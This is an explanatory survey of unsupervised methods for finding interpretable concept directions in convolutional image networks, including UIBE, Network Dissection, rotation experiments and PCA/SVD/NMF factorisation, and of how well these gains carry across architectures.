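# Unsupervised discovery of interpretable bases in convolutional networks, and how far the gains carry across architectures

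## Directions and concept detectors in an image network

A convolutional neural network classifies an image by passing it through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those in the layer below. The output is easy to read because it consists of one score per named class, such as "kitchen" or "tabby cat", but the numbers in the layers in between have no such labels. Interpretability research tries to describe these layers in human terms, and one approach looks for concepts (sky, wheel, fur, the colour red) in the geometry of a layer's numbers. Some methods of this kind need images in which people have outlined every concept by hand. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas, 2023) introduced a method that doesn't need them, called UIBE. UIBE and its successors make several networks easier to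 describe, as measured by their authors. It is less clear how far these gains carry from one network design to another, partly because "carry" has more than one meaning.

### From an image to patch embeddings

A convolutional layer has a set of filters, each a small block of weights. The layer slides each filter across its input, a grid of numbers, and at every position multiplies the weights by the numbers under them and adds the products. This produces a map with one number per position, high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. The map is called a *channel*, and much of the literature also calls it a neuron or a unit. In most of the networks discussed here, a step called the ReLU then replaces negative numbers with zero.

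A layer with *D* filters therefore produces *D* numbers at every position of its grid. The numbers at one position form a vector **x**. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) calls this vector a *patch embedding* because it corresponds to one patch of the input image. If *D* is 512, the vector marks a point in a 512-dimensional space, just as a pair of numbers marks a point on a sheet of paper. The height and width of the grid determine how many points each image contributes but add no dimensions.

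*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) lists the layer shapes of the ResNet-50 network. An input of 224 × 224 pixels ends up as a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 channels, so one photograph gives 49 points in a 2,048-dimensional space. A collection of 63,000 images gives about three million points.

### Directions, rotations and thresholds

A *direction* is a vector **w** of length one in this space. The *projection* of a patch embedding **x** onto it is the sum of products **w** · **x** = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*_D*x*_D, which measures how far the embedding extends along **w**. If **w** has a 1 in one channel and zeros elsewhere, the projection is that channel's value. The *D* directions of this form are the *natural basis*, and anyone who inspects a network neuron by neuron is using this basis.

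In linear algebra, a basis of a 512-dimensional space has exactly 512 independent vectors. Interpretability researchers use the word more loosely, for any set of directions that describes a layer. A labelled basis in the 2023 UIBE experiments has 660 directions in a 512-dimensional space, and sparse autoencoders exceed the number of dimensions by far more. A *rotation* gives a basis in the strict sense, replacing the natural axes with another full set of mutually perpendicular ones. It preserves the distances between patch embeddings, so it adds no information and only changes which patterns show up on a single axis.

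A direction **w** and a threshold *b* together form a *concept detector*, which detects the concept in a patch when **w** · **x** − *b* > 0. Running the detector at every grid position produces a mask over the image. For learning, Doumanoglou and colleagues use a smooth version of this rule, σ((**w** · **x** − *b*)/*M*), where σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, and *M* sets how gradually confidence rises around the threshold.

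An example with two invented neurons shows what a rotation can do. An ordinary patch gives both neurons the value 5. A car in the patch raises both by 4, while sky lowers neuron 1 by 4 and raises neuron 2 by 4. The last two columns of the table give the projections onto axes rotated by 45 degrees, (1, 1)/√2 for car and (−1, 1)/√2 for sky.

| Patch contains | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Car direction | Sky direction |
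|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 5 | 7.1 | 0 |
| Car | 9 | 9 | 12.7 | 0 |
| Sky | 1 | 9 | 7.1 | 5.7 |
| Car and sky | 5 | 13 | 12.7 | 5.7 |

No threshold on either neuron alone can be used to pick out the cars. Neuron 2 gives the same value for a car as for sky, and neuron 1 gives the same value for a patch with both car and sky as for a patch with neither. After the rotation, a threshold of 10 on the first axis separates out every car, and a threshold of 3 on the second separates out all the sky.

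The example works because a car and sky cause shifts that are perpendicular to each other. If the two shifts were 60 degrees apart, no rotation would give two clean readings, but a pair of directions that are not perpendicular still could.

### Whether concepts lie along directions

All of this assumes that concepts correspond to directions, an assumption known as the *linear representation hypothesis*. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong form, in which networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak form, in which they represent some features that way. The strong form has counterexamples, mostly from language models. Several of these models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form is hard to refute but also hard to build on, because success with one feature in one model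 does not guarantee success with another feature or model. Lee and colleagues conclude that such a claim is well defined only when the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the test data are specified.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) provided early evidence from image networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They collected the images that most strongly activate single neurons of AlexNet, an image classifier, and did the same for random directions in the same layer. The two sets of images looked equally coherent to them, so they concluded that meaning lies in the space as a whole rather than in individual neurons. They judged the images by eye and considered only the most extreme ones for each direction.

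A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers fit to the activations of one layer without changing the network. If it succeeds, flat boundaries in that layer's space are enough to separate the categories. Alain and Bengio fitted probes throughout ResNet-50 and found that the error on held-out images fell at almost every step, from 0.94 after the first block of layers to 0.31 after the last. This is one reason why the search for concept directions concentrates on late layers. But these probes predicted the classes that the network had trained on, from activations pooled over the whole image. Training pushes the last layers to make those classes linearly separable, because the network's own final layer is a linear classifier. The results therefore don't show that flat boundaries can also pick out concepts such as wheels or fur, which need separate tests.

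In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) studied 682 annotated concepts, mainly in AlexNet. For each concept, they compared the best single filter with a learned weighting of all filters in the layer. On average the weighting outlined the concept better, and for some colours it did up to four times as well. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, performance peaked with about 8 filters for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. The weights define a direction, but each filter's activations first passed through a separate threshold, so the direction is in a space of on-off values, not raw activations.

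A direction that separates a concept from everything else in one set of images may not do so in another. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested 46 image models, including convolutional ones, in *Do vision models know that three is three?* Within a group of images, such as handwritten digits, they paired each "2" with a similar "3", took the difference between the two embeddings, and measured whether these differences pointed the same way. The differences aligned more than chance predicts in 99.1% of tests. When the direction came from one group and the pairs from another, such as digits and raised fingers, the share fell to 52.2%. It was 99.3% for the change from dog to horse but only 18.3% for the change from dry to wet. The embeddings describe whole images, and better-than-chance alignment is a weak standard. Even so, the result makes it risky to assume that a concept has a single direction.

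### The case for subspaces

The main rival view is that each concept has several dimensions. In *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023) rank the options from least to most freedom: single neurons, perpendicular directions at any rotation, directions at any angle to one another, and linear subspaces. A subspace is the set of all points reachable by scaling and adding a few vectors, such as a plane through the origin. Their earlier paper, *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)* (2022), argues that one dimension is generally too few because an abstract concept covers diverse things.

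One method first groups patch embeddings so that any member of a group can be reconstructed from a few others. It then finds the main axes of variation within each group, and those axes span the concept. The method splits a new embedding into one component per concept plus a remainder, and the length of each component measures how strongly its concept is present. A concept with only one axis is a direction.

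Vielhaben and colleagues report that they need far fewer subspaces than directions to account for a given share of a network's predictions. This is weaker evidence for subspaces than it seems, because the comparison counts concepts rather than axes, and a subspace with five axes can capture more than a single direction. The stronger argument is that a concept may be too diverse for one direction to capture. If "car" fills a plane, a method that looks for single directions will either miss part of it or return several directions that all represent "car". Subspaces are harder to interpret, however, because one signed number no longer measures "how much car" is present.

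Some researchers give up linear structure altogether. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of the vision model DINO, proposes that concepts are convex regions, which contain the straight line between any two of their points. Part of its argument depends on how attention heads average their inputs, a mechanism that the standard convolutional networks discussed below lack.

### Working post hoc and without labels

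A *post hoc* method analyses the activations of a trained network without changing its weights. The alternative is to train a new network with interpretable channels, but this does not help anyone understand a network already in use.

The usual way to find concept directions post hoc is *supervised*. Interpretable Basis Decomposition, a method from 2018, trains one linear classifier per concept to separate patches that show the concept from those that don't. Because the classifier works on patches, someone has to mark which pixels belong to a car, rather than just label the image as containing one. Broden, the dataset that most of this work relies on, has such annotations for many of its 1,197 concepts, across some 63,000 images. These annotations are expensive to produce, and Broden's everyday scenes are of little use for a network trained on X-rays. Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues also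 point out in *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* that whoever chooses the concepts in advance biases the explanation towards their own expectations.

An *unsupervised* method searches for directions using only the activations. Only the search is unsupervised, since the networks themselves learned from class labels. The resulting directions have no names, so researchers use Broden to name and score them, matching each direction to the concept whose annotated regions its mask overlaps best. Where no annotations exist, someone has to look at the patches with the largest projections and decide what they have in common.

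### The networks and their training sets

Seven network designs recur, the newest of them from 2019.

| Network | Design | Channels in the last convolutional layer | Training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Five convolutional layers; began the modern wave in 2012 | 256 | Places365 |
| VGG16 | A plain stack of 16 weight layers with small filters | 512 | ImageNet |
| GoogLeNet | Filters of several sizes side by side in each block | 1,024 | ImageNet |
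| Inception-v3 | A refined successor to GoogLeNet | 2,048 | ImageNet |
| ResNet18 | 18 layers; each block adds a correction to its own input | 512 | Places365 |
| ResNet50 | The same idea with 50 layers | 2,048 | Moments in Time |
| EfficientNet-b0 | The smallest of a family that scales depth, width and resolution together | 1,280 | ImageNet |

ImageNet consists of photographs in 1,000 classes, mostly objects and animals. Places365 covers 365 kinds of scene, and Moments in Time has a million short videos labelled by the action they show. The pairings in the last column come from UIBE and its direct successors; other researchers combine the networks and datasets differently. The earlier papers use a variant of VGG16 with batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations during training.

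Each architecture in the table was trained on only one dataset, so no comparison isolates the effect of the training data. VGG16 and EfficientNet share a dataset, so comparing them tests the effect of architecture. But when a method does better on ResNet18 than on VGG16, the cause may be the architecture or the fact that one network learned scenes and the other objects.

### Three senses of transfer

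*Transfer of the method* means that running the procedure afresh on a new network again gives a more interpretable basis than the natural basis of neurons. After their main experiments on ResNet18 and VGG16, Doumanoglou and colleagues applied UIBE to AlexNet and GoogLeNet, learning the directions from scratch for each network. On both, the learned basis scored higher than the natural one.

*Transfer of the settings* is a stronger requirement. These methods balance several competing goals, whose weights somebody has to choose. In *Concept Basis Extraction for Latent Space Interpretation of Image Classifiers*, Doumanoglou, Zarpalas and Driessens (2024) tuned these weights on ResNet18 using Broden's annotations, then used the same values on ResNet50. The result again outperformed the neurons. This kind of transfer matters most to people without labels, who cannot tell a good setting from a bad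 one.

*Transfer of the directions* concerns the networks rather than the procedure. For example, if ResNet18 has a direction for sky, ResNet50 may or may not have one that picks out the same patches. The two vectors can't be compared directly because one has 512 entries and the other 2,048. Equal sizes would not solve the problem because, as Alain and Bengio note, neurons may have entirely different roles in two separately trained copies of one model. The comparison has to use either the images on which the detectors fire or relations among concepts. Fong and Vedaldi, for instance, fitted vectors for Broden's concepts in AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet, so one can check whether concepts that lie close together in one network also lie close together in another.

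## Network Dissection and the neurons as a starting basis

The channels of a convolutional layer already form a basis, and replacing it makes sense only if the new basis is easier to interpret. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) made that comparison possible with a procedure that gives each channel a name and a score. The procedure works for any direction, and Doumanoglou and colleagues later used it to label the directions that UIBE learns.

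### How a channel gets its name

The names come from Broden, which Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing datasets. It has labels for 584 kinds of object, 468 kinds of scene and 11 colours, as well as parts, materials and textures. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to whole images. A program assigned the colour labels. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the front leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Coverage is uneven, with an average of 59,250 images per colour and only 38 per scene.

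For a channel *k*, the procedure has five steps.

1. Run the network on every Broden image and record the channel's value at every grid position.
2. Find the threshold *T*_k that only 0.5% of these values exceed.
3. Enlarge the channel's map for each image to the size of the annotations, interpolating between grid points, and mark every pixel where the value is at least *T*_k. The marked pixels are the channel's mask.
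4. For every concept *c*, count the pixels that lie in both the mask and the annotated region, and the pixels that lie in at least one of them. Add up each count over the images and divide the first total by the second. The result is the IoU.
5. Name the channel after the concept with the highest IoU. If that IoU is above 0.04, the channel counts as a detector.

The IoU is Σ|*M*_k(**x**) ∩ *L*_c(**x**)| / Σ|*M*_k(**x**) ∪ *L*_c(**x**)|, where *M*_k(**x**) is the mask on image **x** and *L*_c(**x**) is the annotated region. The sums leave out images that have no labels of the concept's category, since a lamp detector can't be checked on an image without any object labels. A layer's score is its number of *unique detectors*, the distinct concepts that at least one channel detects, so ten channels for "lamp" count as one.

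The table works through an invented case with one channel, the concept "lamp" and three images of 10,000 pixels each.

| Image | Lamp pixels | Mask pixels | In both | In at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom with a large lamp | 250 | 120 | 100 | 270 |
| Office with a small lamp | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Street with a bright window | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 350 | 150 | 100 | 400 |

The IoU is 100/400 = 0.25. It is below 1 because the channel's mask leaves out part of the large lamp, misses another lamp and wrongly includes a window.

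A value of 0.25 is excellent for a real channel. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the study, singles out bus and airplane detectors above that value as especially good. The cut-off of 0.04 is far more lenient. If a mask and a concept cover equal areas, an overlap of just under 8% of each is enough to pass. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors in every network but not the ranking of the networks.

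The 0.5% threshold favours small, specific things, as intended. Suppose a colour covers 20% of all pixels in Broden. A mask that covers 0.5% of them can reach an IoU of at most about 0.5/20 = 0.025 with that colour, so no channel can count as its detector, however closely it follows the colour. A channel's name also depends partly on how much of its activation range is included. Zhou and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.25% to 4% and found that looser ones gave more channels the names of colours and textures. At a loose threshold, a channel that picked out paintings and another that picked out horses both matched "brown" best.

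Bau and colleagues also checked the names with human raters, who saw 15 images per channel with the regions of strongest activation highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic names, compared with 91% of names written by other people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The check covered only channels that people had already found interpretable, 194 of the 256 in the last layer. It also couldn't correct for concepts missing from Broden. A channel that reliably detects the corner of a room gets a low score because Broden has no label for it.

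### The rotation experiment

The score let Bau and colleagues test the claim by Szegedy and colleagues that random directions are as meaningful as neurons. If the claim is right, rotating the axes of a layer should change which concepts have detectors but not how many do.

Bau and colleagues used the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to classify 205 kinds of scene. They drew a rotation *Q* of its 256-dimensional space uniformly at random, applied it to the patch embeddings and repeated the procedure on the 256 new axes. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%. They also applied partial rotations *Q*^α, which move the axes gradually from the neurons (α = 0) to the full random rotation (α = 1), and the count fell as α increased. Zhou and colleagues then repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on Places365 and one on ImageNet. Both lost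 detectors, and the Places365 network, which had more to begin with, lost more.

The rotated layer is just as useful for classification, because the layers above can reverse the rotation. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the top layers of AlexNet from scratch, the network reached 51.9% accuracy with the original axes and 51.7% with rotated ones. So a network's accuracy doesn't determine how interpretable its neurons are.

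Random axes probably do badly because each one mixes many channels. A random unit direction in 256 dimensions gives a typical channel a weight of about ±1/16. Its largest projections come from patches where many small contributions happen to add up, and those patches may have nothing nameable in common.

Random directions looked meaningful to Szegedy and colleagues because they had judged only the top-scoring images, which, as they acknowledged, left a network's behaviour on the rest of its inputs unexplained. A direction can do well on its few most extreme images and still be a poor detector. Zhou and colleagues found an example after a random rotation, when the best direction for "head" had top images that looked highly consistent but a lower IoU over the whole of Broden than the best single neuron.

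The 80% figure, though, counts detectors above an IoU cut-off of 0.04, so a modest fall in IoU would remove a large share of them if many neurons score only slightly above it. The experiment also used only AlexNet, which lacks the batch normalisation and residual connections of later designs.

### Other architectures, training data and seeds

Bau and colleagues tested combinations of architecture and training set more systematically than the work on UIBE and its successors. They scored AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG16 and the 152-layer ResNet in versions trained on ImageNet and on Places365. Zhou and colleagues added DenseNet, in which layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers directly. ResNet had the most unique detectors in its last convolutional layer, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on the scenes in Places365 had more detectors than those trained on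 ImageNet, perhaps because recognising a scene such as a kitchen requires recognising the objects in it.

The ranking of architectures depends partly on layer size. A layer with more channels has more chances to match a concept, and Zhou and colleagues list this as a possible bias of their measure. When they divided the number of unique detectors by the number of channels, VGG ranked first. In a separate test on AlexNet, widening the last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 channels produced many more unique detectors at nearly the same accuracy, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 added few.

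To test the effect of random initialization, Bau and colleagues trained AlexNet three more times from different starting weights. The networks had similar accuracy and similar numbers of detectors. This shows that the level of interpretability is stable, though the networks may not detect the same concepts.

The training recipe mattered more than the random seed. Adding batch normalisation raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but significantly reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling lets the axes rotate more freely during training. That explanation is incomplete, since ResNet uses batch normalisation throughout and still had the most unique detectors.

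Training data can also change what an individual neuron detects. Zhou and colleagues continued training an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on Places365. Of the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer, 139 still detected the same concept afterward. One channel changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls, and another changed from dogs to horses.

The neurons are the baseline for judging learned bases. This baseline is lower in an ImageNet network than in a scene network, so the same improvement over the neurons doesn't represent equal success in both networks.

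### What makes the neuron axes special

In a purely linear network, no axes would be special, since each layer could undo any rotation of the one before. The ReLU breaks this symmetry because it acts on each channel separately. Suppose two channels have the values 3 and −3 for an image patch. The ReLU turns them into 3 and 0. If the axes rotate by 45 degrees first, the values become 0 and −4.2, and the ReLU turns both into 0, so no later layer can recover the information that set this patch apart.

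*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) tested whether retraining could make up for rotated axes in a small convolutional network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. Starting from the first layer, they rotated the values just before the ReLU, froze the layer and retrained everything above it, then moved up to the next layer. Retraining could not make up for the rotations, and the error rose about as much as when the frozen layers had random, untrained weights. Zhou and colleagues had found almost no loss, but they rotated the axes *after* the ReLU, where the next operation is linear and can undo the change.

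In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 networks on CIFAR-10, rewarding some for matching the axes of a reference network and others for avoiding them. The matching networks classified images more accurately whichever layer was targeted, and the gap widened with depth. This fits the idea that some axes suit the task better, but the similarity measure also responds to the overall arrangement of the embeddings. A worse arrangement, rather than worse axes, may therefore explain some of the avoiding networks' lower accuracy.

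If the ReLU and the task favour certain axes, separately trained networks should partly agree on them. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compared convolutional networks with different seeds, architectures and training sets and found that their neurons matched better than rotated axes did. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) extended this to brains and found consistent axes between individuals, between networks with different architectures and learning objectives, and between brain systems and networks trained on the same kind of input.

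Their test resembles the rotation experiment, with a second network or a brain in place of Broden. For each neuron in the second system, it finds the most strongly correlated neuron in the first, then measures how well the two neurons' responses agree on new inputs. Because a rotation preserves distances, any drop in agreement after rotating the first system must come from the change of axes.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) offers a possible reason for such agreement by proving that minimal solutions to hard tasks share their axes, because the task leaves few alternatives. Practical image networks are usually much larger than they need to be, so the proof doesn't establish how closely their axes should agree. Brown and colleagues found that the neurons of separately trained networks were far from a one-to-one match, even in very wide networks.

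De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, distinguish recurrence from interpretability. An axis may recur in many networks without matching anything a person can name, or have a clear meaning but occur in only one network. The brain comparisons concern recurrence, and the main evidence for interpretability is still the count of Broden concepts.

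### Better than random, but not the best

Scoring higher than random rotations is only weak evidence that the neurons are the best basis. A rotation in 256 dimensions has 256 × 255/2 = 32,640 independent angles, so ten random draws reveal almost nothing about the best choice. UIBE's learned rotations, for example, score higher than the neurons.

The same gap appears when the goal is agreement between systems. De Varda and colleagues applied the test of Khosla and colleagues to 12 language models and added a third condition, a rotation optimised for the best possible match. When they compared one model with the others, the average correlation was 0.27 for the original axes, 0.25 for randomly rotated ones, and much higher for the optimised ones. They note that the original axes come much closer to the optimum in convolutional networks. That optimum is for matching another system's axes, so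 we can't infer from it how much room is left for axes that match named concepts.

Some individual neurons are poor axes for that purpose. A *polysemantic* neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things, as neuron 2 did to cars and sky in the earlier example. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) used optimisation to create images that strongly activate single neurons in the fully connected layers of a classifier. For one neuron, the image blended a yellow dog and a bathtub. Bau and colleagues found a channel in GoogLeNet that responds to both white ellipsoids and jets. Their procedure records only the best-matching concept, so it can count a neuron as a detector for one thing and miss its other responses.

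*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) generated sets of four images for single neurons and for features from sparse autoencoders, and had GPT-5.4 rate how clearly each set showed a shared concept. The images for a single neuron often emphasised different textures or object fragments. Image generators can introduce inconsistencies, but retrieving real images that strongly activated a neuron also gave mixed results.

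A polysemantic neuron, which responds to several things, may still carry more information about one of them than a random direction would, as de Varda and colleagues point out. Finding a better basis depends on why the meanings are mixed, and *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes two possibilities. A network may spread each feature over several neurons, in which case the right combination of neurons can recover it. Or it may represent more features than the layer has dimensions, which is known as *superposition*. The features then can't all be perpendicular, so no rotation can give each its own axis.

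## Factorising activations with PCA, SVD and non-negative matrices

Before UIBE, the usual unsupervised way to look for meaningful combinations of neurons was to factorise the layer's activations into a product of concept directions and concept amounts.

### Directions and amounts

Take the patch embeddings of many images and stack them as the rows of a matrix **A**, with one column per channel. *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (2018) is an early example of this approach. The stacking discards each patch's place in its image, so shuffling the rows makes no difference. A factorisation then approximates the matrix as

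**A** ≈ **UV**ᵀ

The *k* columns of **V** are directions, and each row of **U** holds the amounts of those directions in one patch. A patch embedding becomes a weighted sum, **x** ≈ *u*₁**v**₁ + … + *u*ₖ**v**ₖ. Many pairs **U** and **V** have the same product, because inserting any invertible matrix **M** and its inverse between them leaves the product unchanged: **UV**ᵀ = (**UM**)(**M**⁻¹**V**ᵀ). A method therefore needs a constraint to select one pair, and the methods differ mainly in this constraint.

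*Singular value decomposition* (SVD) writes **A** = **LΣR**ᵀ. The columns of **L** and of **R** are perpendicular unit vectors, and **Σ** is a diagonal matrix whose entries run from largest to smallest. The first *k* columns of **R** serve as directions and the first *k* columns of **LΣ** as amounts. No other choice of *k* directions gives a smaller squared error. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) subtracts the average embedding before applying SVD, so its directions are those along which the embeddings vary most.

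*Non-negative matrix factorisation* (NMF) minimises the sum of squared errors, ‖**A** − **UV**ᵀ‖², with no negative entries allowed in **U** or **V**, so concepts can add up but never cancel. The problem has no closed-form solution, so the usual algorithms alternate between solving for **U** with **V** fixed and solving for **V** with **U** fixed until the error stops falling. Different starting points can lead to different answers.

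The methods divide the same data differently, as an invented example shows. Fur in a patch adds (2, 1, 0) to the values of three channels, and grass adds (0, 1, 2).

| Patch contains | Channel values | NMF: fur | NMF: grass | SVD: along (1, 1, 1)/√3 | SVD: along (1, 0, −1)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fur | 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Grass | 0, 1, 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.7 | −1.4 |
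| Fur and grass | 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 0 |

NMF and SVD both reproduce the channel values exactly with two directions. NMF finds one direction for fur and one for grass, which is the only non-negative solution here apart from changes in order and scale. SVD finds their sum and their difference. A patch with both fur and grass gets 0 on the difference axis, just like an empty patch, and the sum axis gives fur and grass the same value, so no threshold on either axis separates patches with fur from those without. PCA finds the same two directions as SVD, but with the amounts shifted.

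SVD returns only perpendicular directions, so it could not have returned both the fur and grass directions, which are about 78 degrees apart. Even if they had been perpendicular and equally strong, SVD would still have produced their sum and difference, because the sum accounts for the most squared activation.

### Where NMF does not apply

The non-negativity condition suits a layer that ends in a ReLU. EfficientNet instead uses the SiLU, which multiplies each value by its own sigmoid and lets small negative values through, so Doumanoglou and colleagues leave NMF out of their tests on EfficientNet. *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024) avoids the problem by setting negative activations to zero before factorising, which discards whatever information they carried.

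NMF also cannot improve on the neurons unless it uses fewer directions than there are channels. With as many directions as channels, the neurons themselves reproduce **A** exactly, and Doumanoglou and colleagues treat them as the NMF solution.

### Faithful directions and readable ones

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) compares PCA, NMF and k-means clustering, which assigns each patch to the nearest of *k* average embeddings. It applies these methods to the last convolutional layer, one class at a time. The explanations are invertible because the amounts and directions can be multiplied back into activations, which can then be passed through the rest of the network. If the predictions change little, the factorisation is faithful to the network.

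A further advantage of the last convolutional layer is that, in ResNet50, only an average over positions and one linear layer follow it. If **w** holds a class's weights in that linear layer, concept *i* contributes its average amount times **v**ᵢ · **w** to the class score. The weight **v**ᵢ · **w** is the same for every image, so a class can be explained with one number per concept, plus a remainder for what the factorisation missed.

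Zhang and colleagues measured faithfulness on two ResNet50 networks, one for ImageNet and one for 200 bird species, with 5 to 50 concepts per class. PCA was the most faithful and clustering the least. NMF was close behind PCA, but the gap widened as the number of concepts grew. With 30 or more concepts, replacing the activations with their PCA or NMF reconstruction lowered accuracy by 2–5%.

In the interpretability test, 157 people recruited online were each assigned to one method and one network. They saw an image with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five in the same class, each illustrated by five example images. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

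| Network and data | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF beat PCA in all three cases (p < 0.001), including on a second architecture. Its lead over clustering was significant only on Inception-v3, so the evidence for preferring NMF to clustering comes from one network and fewer than twenty people per group. Participants' ratings of the explanations hardly differed between methods. The test images came from the top 10% for each concept, so the results don't show how the directions behave on ordinary patches. The early work on random directions has the same gap.

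PCA is the most faithful method but the hardest to interpret. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because PCA moves the origin and allows negative amounts, so an axis may point in a direction that matches no concept. Clustering can split one concept into two, because patches with a little fur and patches with a lot of fur lie along the same direction but at different distances from the origin.

### One problem with several constraints

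*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) treats all these methods as *dictionary learning*, which means rebuilding data from a limited stock of vectors. They all minimise ‖**A** − **UV**ᵀ‖², but under different constraints. K-means assigns each patch exactly one concept, with a coefficient of 1. PCA requires perpendicular directions, and NMF forbids negative entries. A sparse autoencoder, covered in a later section, uses a neural network to compute the coefficients and allows only a few of them to be nonzero.

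*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) extends the scheme to networks trained with labelled concepts and describes its geometry. Combining directions in non-negative amounts can produce only points in a cone. In the example above, the cone is the flat wedge between the fur and grass directions, and it contains all four patches. If negative amounts were allowed, the same two directions could produce any point in the plane.

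Fel and colleagues ran PCA, k-means and NMF on the penultimate layer of three ImageNet networks for ten classes. To test stability, they repeated each extraction on different subsets of the images, matched the resulting directions and measured how far they disagreed.

| Measure | Network | PCA | K-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | EfficientNetV2 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Reconstruction error | ResNet50 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
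| Reconstruction error | MobileNetV2 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Share of amounts equal to zero | EfficientNetV2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Share of amounts equal to zero | ResNet50 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Share of amounts equal to zero | MobileNetV2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Disagreement between subsets | EfficientNetV2 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Disagreement between subsets | ResNet50 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Disagreement between subsets | MobileNetV2 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

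On each measure, the three methods rank in the same order on every network, which is good evidence that these properties come from the constraints and not from one architecture. NMF reconstructs activations almost as accurately as PCA, and its directions depend much less on the choice of images. Oddly, the comparison includes NMF on EfficientNetV2, which also uses SiLU, without explaining how the negative activations were handled.

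None of these numbers measures whether a direction matches something people can name. Fel and colleagues rely on earlier human studies and on example images for one class, rabbits, to assess that. The sparse autoencoder appears only in those images, so the common framework does not include a numerical comparison of all four methods.

They also point out that PCA may leave out features common to all the images. For example, if every photograph of a dog contains a dog's head, the head contributes little to the variation among the photographs.

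### Splitting singular vectors that mix concepts

Graziani and colleagues accept that a singular vector can mix concepts, and try to separate the concepts afterwards. They average each image's activations over all positions, so their matrix has one row per image instead of one per patch. They apply SVD to images from all 1,000 ImageNet classes together, then rank the singular vectors for each class. The score compares how strongly a vector affects that class's output with how strongly it affects the outputs for images of other classes, measured in standard deviations of the latter.

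The final step clusters the images with the largest projections onto a chosen vector. If they fall into several groups, the average of each group becomes a separate concept vector. For the class "police van", the top singular vector responded both to parts of vans and to dogs. Clustering split it into one vector for the police markings and another for dog fur. The drawback is that the new vectors are no longer perpendicular.

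The main experiments used Inception-v3. By the same clustering criterion, most singular vectors in the layer studied needed no splitting, but many neurons did. Thirty people were shown sets of five image regions, four from one concept and one from another, and picked the odd one out 88% of the time. When participants judged each other's names for the concepts, agreement exceeded 91% on every question. The study had no comparison group, so neurons or NMF directions might have done as well on the same ten questions.

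To check that the network uses the concepts, Graziani and colleagues zeroed the weights linked to the largest entries of the five top-ranked concept vectors. Accuracy on validation images fell from 0.762 to 0.676, whereas zeroing random weights reduced it to 0.734. However, this procedure disables whole channels and anything else they encode, so the drop is not purely the effect of removing the five concept vectors.

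Their evidence from a second architecture, ResNet50, consists of pictures. The method again found zebra stripes, fish fins and van tyres, which hints that the two networks share some concepts, but the authors picked out the resemblances by eye in a handful of classes.

### Concepts that the classifier relies on

A factorisation can reconstruct the activations well and still produce concepts that play no part in the network's decision. For example, a network may encode the grass around a dog without using it to recognise the breed. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by estimating how much each concept matters to the decision after the factorisation is done.

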